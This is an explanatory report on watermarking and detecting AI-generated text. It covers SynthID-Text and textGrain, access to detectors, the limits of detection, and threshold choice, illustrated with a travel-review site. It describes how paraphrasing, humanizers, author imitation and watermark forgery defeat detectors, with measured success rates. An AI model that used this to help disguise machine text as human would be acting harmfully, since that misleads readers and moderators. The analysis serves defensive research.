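Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes it as a keyed tournament. The program samples several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. The key and the last few tokens determine each candidate's score, which can be as simple as 0 or 1. The program compares candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and breaks ties at random. It then compares the winners using new scores, and repeats this until one token is left. To check a text, the key holder recalculates the scores and tests whether they are higher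 than expected by chance.

A single round with two candidates shows the difference from the earlier scheme. If "good" scores 0 and the other words score 1, "good" wins only when both candidates are "good", which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. If the scores are reversed, "good" wins when at least one candidate is "good", which happens 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of the time.

| Chance of "good" | When the key disfavours it | When the key favours it | Average |
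|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues, δ = 2 | 17% | 92% | 54% |
| SynthID-Text, one round | 36% | 84% | 60% |

Over many contexts, SynthID-Text leaves the word's average frequency unchanged, while the earlier scheme makes likely words rarer. SynthID-Text has a second mode that gives up some text quality for a stronger watermark, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper.

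Google tested the quality-preserving mode on users of its Gemini chatbot. The researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million answers, some with the watermark and some without, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. They found no statistically significant difference, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). This is good evidence that the watermark does not noticeably spoil the answers, but the ratings do not measure how often a checker would find the watermark after someone had edited an answer and posted it elsewhere.

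### Watermarks in current products

Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in August 2026, and by early December its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support it. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

OpenAI uses a different method, textGrain. In October 2026 it announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks, and that business customers elsewhere could turn the watermark on. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's test results at a target false-positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse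 on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

These results are weaker than those of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who detected more passages of the same length with a far lower false-positive rate. The models and texts differed, so the comparison is rough. One likely reason is that textGrain is designed to limit how much the key can determine the next word, which keeps a model's answers varied but leaves less of a pattern to detect.

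Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyzed how editing affects detection. They considered texts of *n* tokens in which the share of tokens still carrying the watermark shrinks as *n*^−*p* and the freedom of word choice shrinks as *n*^−*q*. In its basic form, textGrain remains detectable in long texts if *p* + *q* is below 1/2. Two older kinds of watermark remain detectable under a looser condition, that 2*p* + *q* is below 1.

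If *q* is 0.4, for example, *p* can be almost 0.1 for textGrain and almost 0.3 for the others. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the watermark would then have to survive in roughly 40% of the tokens for textGrain but only 6% for the others. These percentages illustrate the gap but are not exact limits, because the result describes what happens as texts become very long.

### Who can run the check

Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations, along with selected businesses that must check their own Claude text. OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations can use its detector. A travel site that wants to check a suspicious review may not qualify to use either detector. It would also have to check the review separately for each company, because each has its own key.

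Desyatirikov tried to find out whether Claude Fable 5.1 had a watermark without using the key. The test made the model choose between words such as "plums" and "limes" after different strings of digits, because a watermark should make its preference between the words vary with the string. The first ten versions of the test found no watermark, even though Anthropic says the model has one.

One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a passage unmarked when the tokens just before it have already appeared earlier. If the program also counts tokens in the prompt as earlier appearances, a test that asks the model to copy digits from the prompt will miss the watermark. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on an open model known to have a watermark.

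A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's choices and almost none in two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. The result was still "inconclusive" by the planned criteria, mainly because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some strings more often than others. An unmarked open model showed a shift of the same size. Outsiders therefore have no reliable way to check for the watermark without the key.

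### Searching a provider's stored outputs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposes that a model's provider store its outputs and compare a disputed text with every one of them. The provider flags the text if a stored output is similar enough. The comparison can use meaning as well as exact wording, so it may still find a review after someone has rephrased it.

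Checking a generation record works on some texts that a watermark check would miss. If a guest asks a model to correct a few commas in her review, nearly all the words are still hers and contain no watermark, but the provider has a copy of the corrected version. A record may also show when the model produced a text and for which account. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the user.

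*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites research in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced this method's accuracy by 75%. It is unclear whether the search failed to recognise the same content or the paraphrasing changed the meaning. Short, conventional reviews are also likely to resemble stored outputs by coincidence, and this will happen more often as the database grows.

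Keeping a generation record means a serious loss of privacy, because the provider has to store the private letters, medical questions and drafts of everyone who uses the model in order to find a few fraudsters. Deleting a conversation at a user's request also removes the evidence. Even a search result that shows only "match found" could reveal to an employer that an employee had used a chatbot, so a provider would need to restrict who can search as well as what they can see.

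### Missing, weakened and forged watermarks

The program that picks the tokens normally adds the watermark, so a company cannot guarantee that it will appear when other people run an openly available model on their own computers. Anthropic also warns that six of its older models may not reliably produce the watermark under some settings.

A watermark also needs words that the model was free to choose. A long quotation, a list of facts or a piece of code may contain too few. Light proofreading has the same problem. If a model changes five tokens in a 100-token review, all to favoured ones, and half of the other 95 are favoured by chance, the count is 52.5 and *z* is only 0.5. But a model chooses every word of a translation, so if a guest writes her review in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry the watermark, although the experiences and opinions are hers.

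Editing weakens a watermark gradually. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them favoured, and calculated that *z* would still be about 6.3 if an attacker who knew the key changed 200 of them in the most damaging way. OpenAI's own results are much less reassuring. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. The calculation assumed a long text and the strongest possible watermark, so OpenAI's figure is a better guide to ordinary posts.

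*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) found that some users called Anthropic's watermark useless because it was easy to remove, while others objected that nobody could escape it. Both objections are partly right, since a long text will probably keep the watermark after light editing but will lose it if thoroughly rewritten.

Forgery creates the opposite error, a watermark on text that the company's model did not write. Researchers have studied "watermark stealing", in which an attacker learns enough about a watermark's pattern from a model's answers to imitate it. Desyatirikov also cites work showing that a model can acquire a watermark by training on another model's marked text. A study by the European Commission (2026) therefore includes resistance to forgery among its criteria for judging these methods.

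An attacker can also alter a watermarked text. In a watermarked review of 200 tokens, 160 of them favoured, changing the pool's closing time from "ten" to "six" would reduce the favoured count by at most two and leave *z* above 8. The altered sentence would then appear to be the model's own output.

### Marking laws in December 2026

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, including plain text, in a machine-readable form, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, says that an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, a deadline that has just passed. The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied. Providers do not have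 to add watermarks to text generated before August.

A separate EU code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, includes a requirement on making watermark detectors interoperable. PPC Land gives the deadline as 2 February 2027.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also cover text. They require a visible notice on many kinds of generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside its contents. Neither label has to be built into the wording itself, so someone who copies only the text of a review into a booking site leaves both behind.

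California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, but not in plain text. A 2025 amendment set its start date at 2 August 2026.

### Why a watermark is not a sign of deceit

A watermark is evidence that a company's model produced or processed some of the wording. An honest guest's machine-translated review and a fraudster's invented one can carry the same watermark. OpenAI similarly says that its marks on images and audio do not guarantee that the content is accurate.

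A missing watermark is weak evidence of human authorship, because much machine text has no watermark that a checker could find. Suppose half of a site's reviews are machine-written, but only 30% of those come from a product that watermarks its text and whose detector the site can use. If that detector catches 80% of watermarked reviews, it will flag 24% of the machine-written reviews and miss the other 76%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it will find no watermark in 99% of the human reviews. Finding no watermark would therefore lower the probability that a review was machine-written only from 50% to about 43%.

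## Text that has been rewritten or made to imitate a person

Watermarks and detector scores both depend on the exact words of a text, so rewriting can defeat both. A humanizer is a tool that rewrites machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Honest people also have models rewrite their work, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that studies of evasion do not separate editing meant to fool a detector from editing meant to help the reader.

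Generators and detectors have changed in response to each other. In 2019 the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself, but later detectors had to recognize text from many models. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) traces the boom in commercial humanizers to a 2023 study in which automatic paraphrasing got past most detectors of the time. Pangram Labs, where the three researchers work, responded by adding humanized text to its training data. *DAMAGE* also found that paraphrasing removes watermarks. On 200-token texts from a small open model, paraphrasing cut the detection rate for the SynthID-Text watermark from 66.5% to 1.5%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

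### Imitating an author

In June 2026 Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on text that imitates a particular author. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 well-known authors and divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Three models each wrote two passages per author, one answering a plain request on a topic and one imitating the author's style using samples of the author's work. This made 297 passages per condition.

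| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitated blogs missed | Imitated fiction missed | Imitated science missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

The detectors caught almost all the text that was requested without asking the model to imitate anyone. Imitation reduced detection most in scientific prose, perhaps because the genre's conventions leave less room for a model's usual style. In one combination of model and genre, Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages, although a sample that small gives only a rough rate.

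The table counts "mixed" verdicts as misses. If an investigator also looked into those, the share of imitations missed would fall to 6.1% with Pangram and 8.8% with GPTZero. The test covered only one form of imitation and did not include humanizers or manual editing. Imitation could do the most harm in messages from someone posing as a colleague, but those are typically far shorter than the passages tested.

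### What rewriting does to a detector's score

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured the effect of one commercial humanizer on 642 published abstracts and a model's rewrites of them. Before the rewrites were humanized, Pangram missed 13% to 20% of them and GPTZero missed 38% to 45%. Afterwards, both missed more than 96%. The detectors also flagged 38% to 80% of abstracts that a model had only polished, so an honest author who used a model for polishing was more likely to be flagged than someone who used the humanizer. The researchers did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense.

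Detection also depends on whether a person or a model wrote the text that was paraphrased. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 detectors on five types of text: human originals, human paraphrases of those originals, machine paraphrases of them, machine-written text, and machine-written text that a model had paraphrased one or three times. The detectors did better on repeatedly paraphrased machine text than on machine paraphrases of human text. Perrone and Romano found the same difference in their benchmark of longer texts.

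The team also measured how similar the texts were in meaning. Machine paraphrases of human text were about three times closer to the human originals than to model-written text. A good paraphrase should keep its meaning, so this result is little evidence about style, but it does confirm that much of the human content survives. Detection was often poor even without that complication. Across the five tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.40 to 0.59 for Binoculars. The tasks used single sentences or pairs of sentences, so these results are a poor guide to longer texts.

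In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) took 92 human-written passages of 80 to 300 words from US federal agencies. They had models rewrite each one in a deliberately stereotyped machine style, full of words like "Furthermore". Four versions of an openly available humanizer then rewrote every draft. The table shows how well five detectors separated the human originals from the drafts and from the humanized versions.

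| Detector | AUROC, machine drafts | AUROC, after humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| RoBERTa detector | 0.435 | 0.661 |

Jev is a general model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, in this case who produced the text. RADAR is a 2023 classifier trained against a paraphrasing program. Jev did best by a wide margin, but at a threshold of 0.5 it also classified 24% of the human originals as machine-written. The test included no current commercial detector.

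On the 38 drafts by 2026 models, the two probability methods did worse than chance. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39, so in more than 60% of random pairs the human original looked more machine-like than the draft. Wang and colleagues do not know why, but formatting was not the cause, because removing line breaks lowered both figures further. All the drafts were rewrites of human passages, whose content a scoring model cannot easily predict, so the result doesn't show that these methods fail on text that a 2026 model writes from scratch.

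Humanizing made the drafts easier for the probability methods to detect. *Detecting the Machine* also reports that light rewriting by a small model made ChatGPT's text more detectable, apparently because the small model added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting lowered the share of texts that scored above the threshold, but on one of the two datasets no detector's AUROC fell below 0.857. The scores had moved towards the middle of the scale, so the detectors still ranked most machine texts above human ones even when they no longer flagged them.

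### How rewriting creates falsehoods

A humanizer can turn a true text into an untrue one. Wang and colleagues tested 11 commercial humanizers on 33 machine-written documents, 20 of which contained a number, date, name or quotation that their program could look for in the rewrite. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of those 20.

Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks. No tool kept more than four of the 15 quoted passages word for word, but only six of those passages were statements by named people. The rest were mostly sample phrases or questions, which a writer can reword without saying anything false. Numbers and names are a better test. Depending on the tool, 11% to 58% of the documents that contained numbers or names had at least one altered, and for ten of the 11 tools the share was more than 20%.

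With about 20 documents per tool, one document changes a rate by roughly five percentage points. The checking program also made mistakes. An AI system that audited a sample of its work agreed with 26 of 31 reported changes. The program also missed some errors. For example, advice to "rest 2–3 days before the event" became "take it easy the day before", and the program missed the change because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

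In the federal texts, the open humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names but reworded 67% to 78% of the quotations, against its instructions. Most of these quotations were statements by named people, so changing the text inside the quotation marks attributed to them words they did not say.

Cruder tools add material that was not in the original text. Masrour and colleagues read the output of 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and found rows of question marks, meaningless phrases and invented citations, which are easy to check. One tool added a reference to "Westwood, 2013" to a sentence about community service.

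Readers cannot assume that text which passes a detector has garbled facts. Across the 11 commercial tools, Wang and colleagues found no reliable relation between how well a tool evaded detection and how many details it kept. A wrong detail also doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. If a guest's humanized review says that the pool closed at nine instead of ten, the tool may have introduced the mistake, and her notes would show whether it did.

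### How detectors have responded

Masrour and colleagues retrained Pangram Labs' classifier on humanized text. They ran both human and machine essays through the better humanizers and labelled each result by whether a human or a machine had written the original. Because humanized text appeared under both labels, the classifier could not rely on the marks of a humanizer to identify machine authorship. The table shows results on student essays at each detector's default threshold.

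| Detector | Machine essays caught | Humanized machine essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram Labs' classifier, before | 100% | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| Pangram Labs' classifier, after | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

Retraining raised the number of human essays wrongly flagged from about three per 1,000 to 34. With each classifier's threshold set to flag 5% of human essays, the old one caught 95.7% of the humanized essays and the new one 98.3%. Much of the improvement in the table therefore came from flagging text more readily, which the company could also have done by lowering the old classifier's threshold.

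Further retraining on paraphrased text may not help much. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found that training on text paraphrased once kept a detector accurate on rewritten text, but adding text paraphrased twice helped little more.

Many robustness tests hide the harm to honest writers because they rewrite only the machine text and compare it with untouched human text. A detector can then do well just by recognising that a text has been altered. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applied the same alterations to both human and machine text. Across nine detectors, the gains seen in one-sided tests disappeared, and in the worst case a detector misclassified 100% of the altered human texts. Masrour and colleagues' training method guards against this, but their results give no rate for human essays that were humanized, so it is unclear how the classifier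 would treat a guest who humanized her own review.

*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) removes the parts of a text that look clearly human-written, then scores what is left. A generated review might contain "We had a lovely stay", which anyone could have written, and dropping that sentence gives more weight to the others. The method made an existing detector more robust to paraphrasing, polishing, and translation into another language and back.

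*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* lists further defences. One detector that adapts while in use improved from 24.1% to 90.5% on text altered to evade it. Searching a provider's 15 million stored outputs found 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But in a test that combined editing, paraphrasing, special instructions and joint writing by people and models, no detector withstood all four.

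New models can also get past a detector without any rewriting. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that it had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It released version 3.3, which it said caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2, which would mean that the older version caught at most half of them. Karr and colleagues used version 3.2, so their result describes a version that the company has since replaced.

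According to The Decoder, the company says that Pangram 4, released that summer, catches 98.83% of texts from 13 common humanizers. It had earlier found that fluent rewrites were easier to detect than clumsy ones, so someone trying to evade it would end up with worse prose. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* explains why detection rates like this deserve less trust than false-positive rates. A company can measure false positives on text written before language models existed, but it can measure misses only on the kinds of evasion its testers thought of.

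### A limit on every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) calculated the best result that any detector could achieve, however well trained. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and machine probabilities of every possible text. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

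Suppose reviews consisted of a single word about the breakfast:

| Word | Share of human reviews | Share of machine reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Generous | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Cold | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, and TV is half of that, or 0.2. A detector that flags "good" catches 70% of machine reviews and wrongly flags 50% of human ones, a gap of 20 points. No other detector can have a larger gap, because sensitivity cannot exceed the false-positive rate by more than TV.

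AUROC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. If sensitivity exceeded the false-positive rate by the full TV until it reached 100%, the area above the curve would be a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. This gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the limit on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector may not reach this limit. In the breakfast example, the best possible AUROC is only 0.605.

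Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as language models advance, they will imitate people better, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text will shrink and detection will become unreliable. The formula relating TV to detection is sound, but their evidence that TV is shrinking is thin. They found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text than smaller ones. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This treats words in the same group as identical, so it can hide real differences between the texts. GPT-2 also wasn't trained on people's preferences, a later step that may cause current models to overuse certain words.

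A detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate cannot exceed TV, so its test results give a minimum for TV on the kind of text tested, apart from sampling error. For Pangram in Epoch AI's test, that minimum is close to 1 for plainly requested passages, about 0.90 for imitations and about 0.75 for imitated scientific prose. Even a TV of 0.75 allows an AUROC of up to 0.97. The TV for ordinary machine prose of 500 words was therefore far above 0.2, the level that would make detection hopeless. Imitation may lower TV, but a lower minimum could also mean that the detector missed differences that exist.

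### Many texts from one source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts this limit for a single text but shows that it rises when a detector can judge several texts from the same source, because small differences between human and machine writing add up.

Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of machine-written reviews and 40% of human ones, and nothing else differs. For a single review, the total variation distance (TV) between machine-written and human text is 0.2. A detector can flag an account if more than half of its reviews contain the phrase.

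| Reviews from one account | Machine accounts flagged | Human accounts flagged | TV | Limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.999 |

The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so when the TV of a single text halves, the number needed roughly quadruples. This holds for any TV above zero.

The team tested this on news and Wikipedia passages that GPT-2 had continued. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. Longer texts also improved detection, even after paraphrasing had lowered one detector's performance by about 15%. The team also estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.97 when a detector looks at sequences of up to six words instead of single words. This result is less convincing because most six-word sequences occur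 only once in a collection of about 1,000 passages, so almost any two sets of passages would look different.

*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives a similar limit that rises towards 1 as a text gets longer, but a higher limit does not guarantee that a real detector improves. Schnell adds that extra text may not improve even the best possible detector, though it cannot make it worse. For example, adding three sentences of directions to the hotel may not help a detector identify who wrote a review.

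### Which assumptions hold

The two theorems are compatible because one limits what a detector can learn from a given amount of text and the other shows what more text can add. Their practical value depends on whether an investigator can get more text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* contrasts a suspected bot, whose posts an investigator can keep collecting, with a student's essay, which is a single text. A guest who posts only one review also gives the investigator a single text.

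Chakraborty and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the texts are independent and come from one source. Twenty-five reviews that a seller produces from the same outline are not independent, because they repeat much of the same evidence. A second version of the theorem covers such cases and requires more texts. An account whose owner writes some posts and generates others violates the single-source assumption.

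Both theorems treat human writing as one known distribution. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, objects that people write differently and that a detector usually doesn't know how a particular person writes. If a share *s* of writers are within a distance *d* of machine text, then

*average false-positive rate* ≥ *s* × (*sensitivity* − *d*)

If 10% of writers produce text within 0.05 of machine text, a detector that detects 80% of machine text must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of human texts on average.

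These numbers are only an illustration. Garland supports them partly with detectors' high false-positive rates on non-native writers' essays in 2023, but those rates may reflect poor detectors more than writers whose style was close to machine text. Such writers were probably rare among the well-known authors in Epoch AI's test, where Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. They could be more common among students or hotel guests, and a detector with a low average false-positive rate can still flag a few people repeatedly.

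For those people, collecting more text makes the error more likely. Suppose a guest uses the telltale phrase in 60% of her reviews, as often as a model does. The detector in the example would wrongly flag her account about 60% of the time after one review and 98% of the time after 101. A comparison with reviews she wrote before language models were available would show that the phrase is her own habit.

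## Setting a threshold and reading a flag

Anyone who acts on a detector's flags needs to know how many are likely to be wrong. That depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of the texts checked that are machine-written.

### What 580 flags contain

Suppose a travel site has 10,000 reviews, and models wrote 500 of them. Of those 500, 200 describe invented stays, and the other 300 come from honest guests who had a model write up their notes. The site's detector has a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 485 of the machine-written reviews and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, 580 in all. If it flags both kinds of machine-written review at the same rate, about 194 of the 580 are machine-written reviews of invented stays.

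The second column shows a much better detector, with the same sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| Flagged reviews | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written and invented | 194 | 194 |
| Machine-written and honest | 291 | 291 |
| Human-written | 95 | about 1 |
| Total | 580 | 486 |
| Share that is machine-written | 84% | 99.8% |
| Share that is machine-written and invented | 33% | 40% |

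The better detector makes almost no mistakes about authorship, but the share of flagged reviews that are both machine-written and invented rises only from 33% to 40%. That share cannot go higher, because only 200 of the 500 machine-written reviews are invented and the detector does not distinguish them from the other 300. A moderator who deleted everything it flagged would remove three honest reviews for every two invented ones.

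People also invent reviews. If one in 20 human reviews is invented, the site has another 475 fakes, and only about five of them are among the 580 flags. In total, the detector would have flagged about 199 of the site's 675 invented reviews.

The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in odds:

*odds after a flag* = *odds before* × *sensitivity* ÷ *false-positive rate*

Before a flag, the odds that a review is machine-written are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. A flag from the first detector multiplies those odds by 97, to about 5 to 1, which is the 84% probability in the table. If models had written only 50 of the 10,000 reviews, a flagged review would have a 33% chance of being machine-written. If they had written half, the chance would be 99%.

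### Choosing a threshold from the cost of each error

A site should set its threshold according to how much harm each kind of error does. The next table gives three invented settings for the first detector and the total harm from its errors on the 10,000 reviews, counting each missed machine-written review as 1.

| Setting | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Cost if a false flag counts 10 | Cost if it counts 0.1 | Cost if it counts 0.01 |
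|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85% | 0.01% | 75 | 1 | **85** | 75 | 75 |
| Middle | 97% | 1% | 15 | 95 | 965 | **25** | 16 |
| Loose | 99% | 5% | 5 | 475 | 4,755 | 53 | **10** |

If a flag leads to a public accusation, a false one does far more harm than a miss, so the strict setting is best. The middle setting suits a site that only asks the guest for a booking number. The loose setting makes sense if a program looks up the booking without the guest knowing.

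If a score were a true probability, the site could skip the table and flag any review whose probability of machine authorship exceeded

*cost of a false flag* ÷ (*cost of a false flag* + *cost of a miss*)

That is 91% in the first case and 9% in the second. But detector scores are often not true probabilities, so counting errors on texts of known origin is safer. The harm from misses is also hard to estimate, because a site seldom learns about them. One way round this, which Jabarian and Imas favour, is to cap the false-positive rate first and then catch as much machine-generated text as the cap allows.

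These harms come from misjudging whether a person or a machine wrote a review. If the site deletes reviews for fraud, deleting the 291 honest machine-written ones is also an error, and no threshold will eliminate such errors.

### Testing the threshold on older texts

A false-positive rate measured on one collection may not hold on another. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of Pangram's classifier to flag 1% of human benchmark texts. When they ran it on web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. At a false-positive rate of 4.5%, the travel site would have 428 false flags instead of 95, and only 53% of the flagged reviews would be machine-written.

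The remedy is to run the detector on texts from the same setting that predate chatbots, since nearly every flag on them must be false. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) did this with 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each containing at least five essays. Applicants in 2020 and 2021 wrote theirs before ChatGPT existed, and the 2022 deadline fell one day after its release.

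| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Applicants with a flagged essay, 2020–2022 | Applicants with a flagged essay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% | 75.6% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% | 45.9% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% | 63.0% |

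The researchers accepted only the first and third definitions, which wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average. Counting "mixed" verdicts would have found more AI use in 2025, but with Pangram it would also have wrongly flagged up to one in eight of the applicants who wrote before chatbots were common.

The false-positive rate per person is higher than the rate per essay because each essay adds another chance of error. For *n* texts with a false-positive rate *f* and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* at 1.4% and five essays, this gives 6.8%, close to the 6.3% for 2020 under Pangram's looser definition. A guest with 50 reviews would have about a 5% chance of a false flag even if the rate per review were only 0.1%.

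The team also found that removing headers, essay questions and leftover formatting changed 1,015 labels, 865 of them from "AI" to something else. A site should therefore clean its old test texts and its new ones in the same way.

Old texts cannot be used to measure a detector's sensitivity, and a small collection of them provides little evidence about very low false-positive rates. If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate below 1% takes about 300 old reviews with no false flags, and confirming one below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

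Not using a detector does not prevent false accusations. The programme never screened its essays, but admissions officers still suspected some of being AI-written. In an experiment, five officers judged up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI-written. Their AUROC was 0.70. About a third of the ratings on the "AI" side of the scale were for essays that GPTZero had labelled human, and the officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected. In the real admissions data, each AI-flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission after adjusting for some 400 applicant characteristics. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of that.

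### New models and several detectors at once

A threshold can keep the same false-positive rate and still miss text from newer models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts from 2009 to 2018. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on rewrites by Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of the rewrites by one new Meta model, but only 3.8% of those by the next, Muse-Glimmer. Detection fell most when a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'.

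Running many detectors together can cover more models, but their false flags add up. When the researchers flagged every abstract that any of 23 detectors flagged, they caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites and wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, compared with about 21% if the detectors' errors had been independent. At the 11.9% rate, the travel site would have about 1,130 false flags. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Anyone who combines detectors should set the threshold for the combination and test it again on text from each important new model.

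### False flags on second-language writers

An average false-flag rate can hide much higher rates for some writers. Suppose 5% of the travel site's human reviews come from people writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of those reviews and 0.5% of the other human reviews. The overall false-flag rate is still about 1%, but about half of the false flags are on reviews by second-language writers.

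The best-known evidence of such a gap comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. The average rate for the TOEFL essays fell to 12% after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and the rate for the American essays rose to 57% after ChatGPT simplified theirs. The detectors were therefore less likely to flag text with a richer vocabulary, even when a machine had supplied that vocabulary.

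Most of those detectors relied on GPT-2, and the TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese forum, so the 61% figure is outdated. More recent rates depend heavily on the detector. Park and colleagues tested 13 freely available detectors on documents that non-native writers produced before ChatGPT, and false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Among the three trained classifiers, all at default settings, MAGE flagged 17% of the documents, RADAR 88% and an old RoBERTa detector 93%. Professional editing lowered MAGE's rate to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's, so polishing one's English doesn't reliably prevent a false flag. One of the study's three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

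Commercial detectors appear to do much better. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But only 1,580 applicants reported English scores over all six years. If half of them applied before chatbots were available, a false-positive rate of 0.8% would produce about six false flags, too few to rule out a moderate gap.

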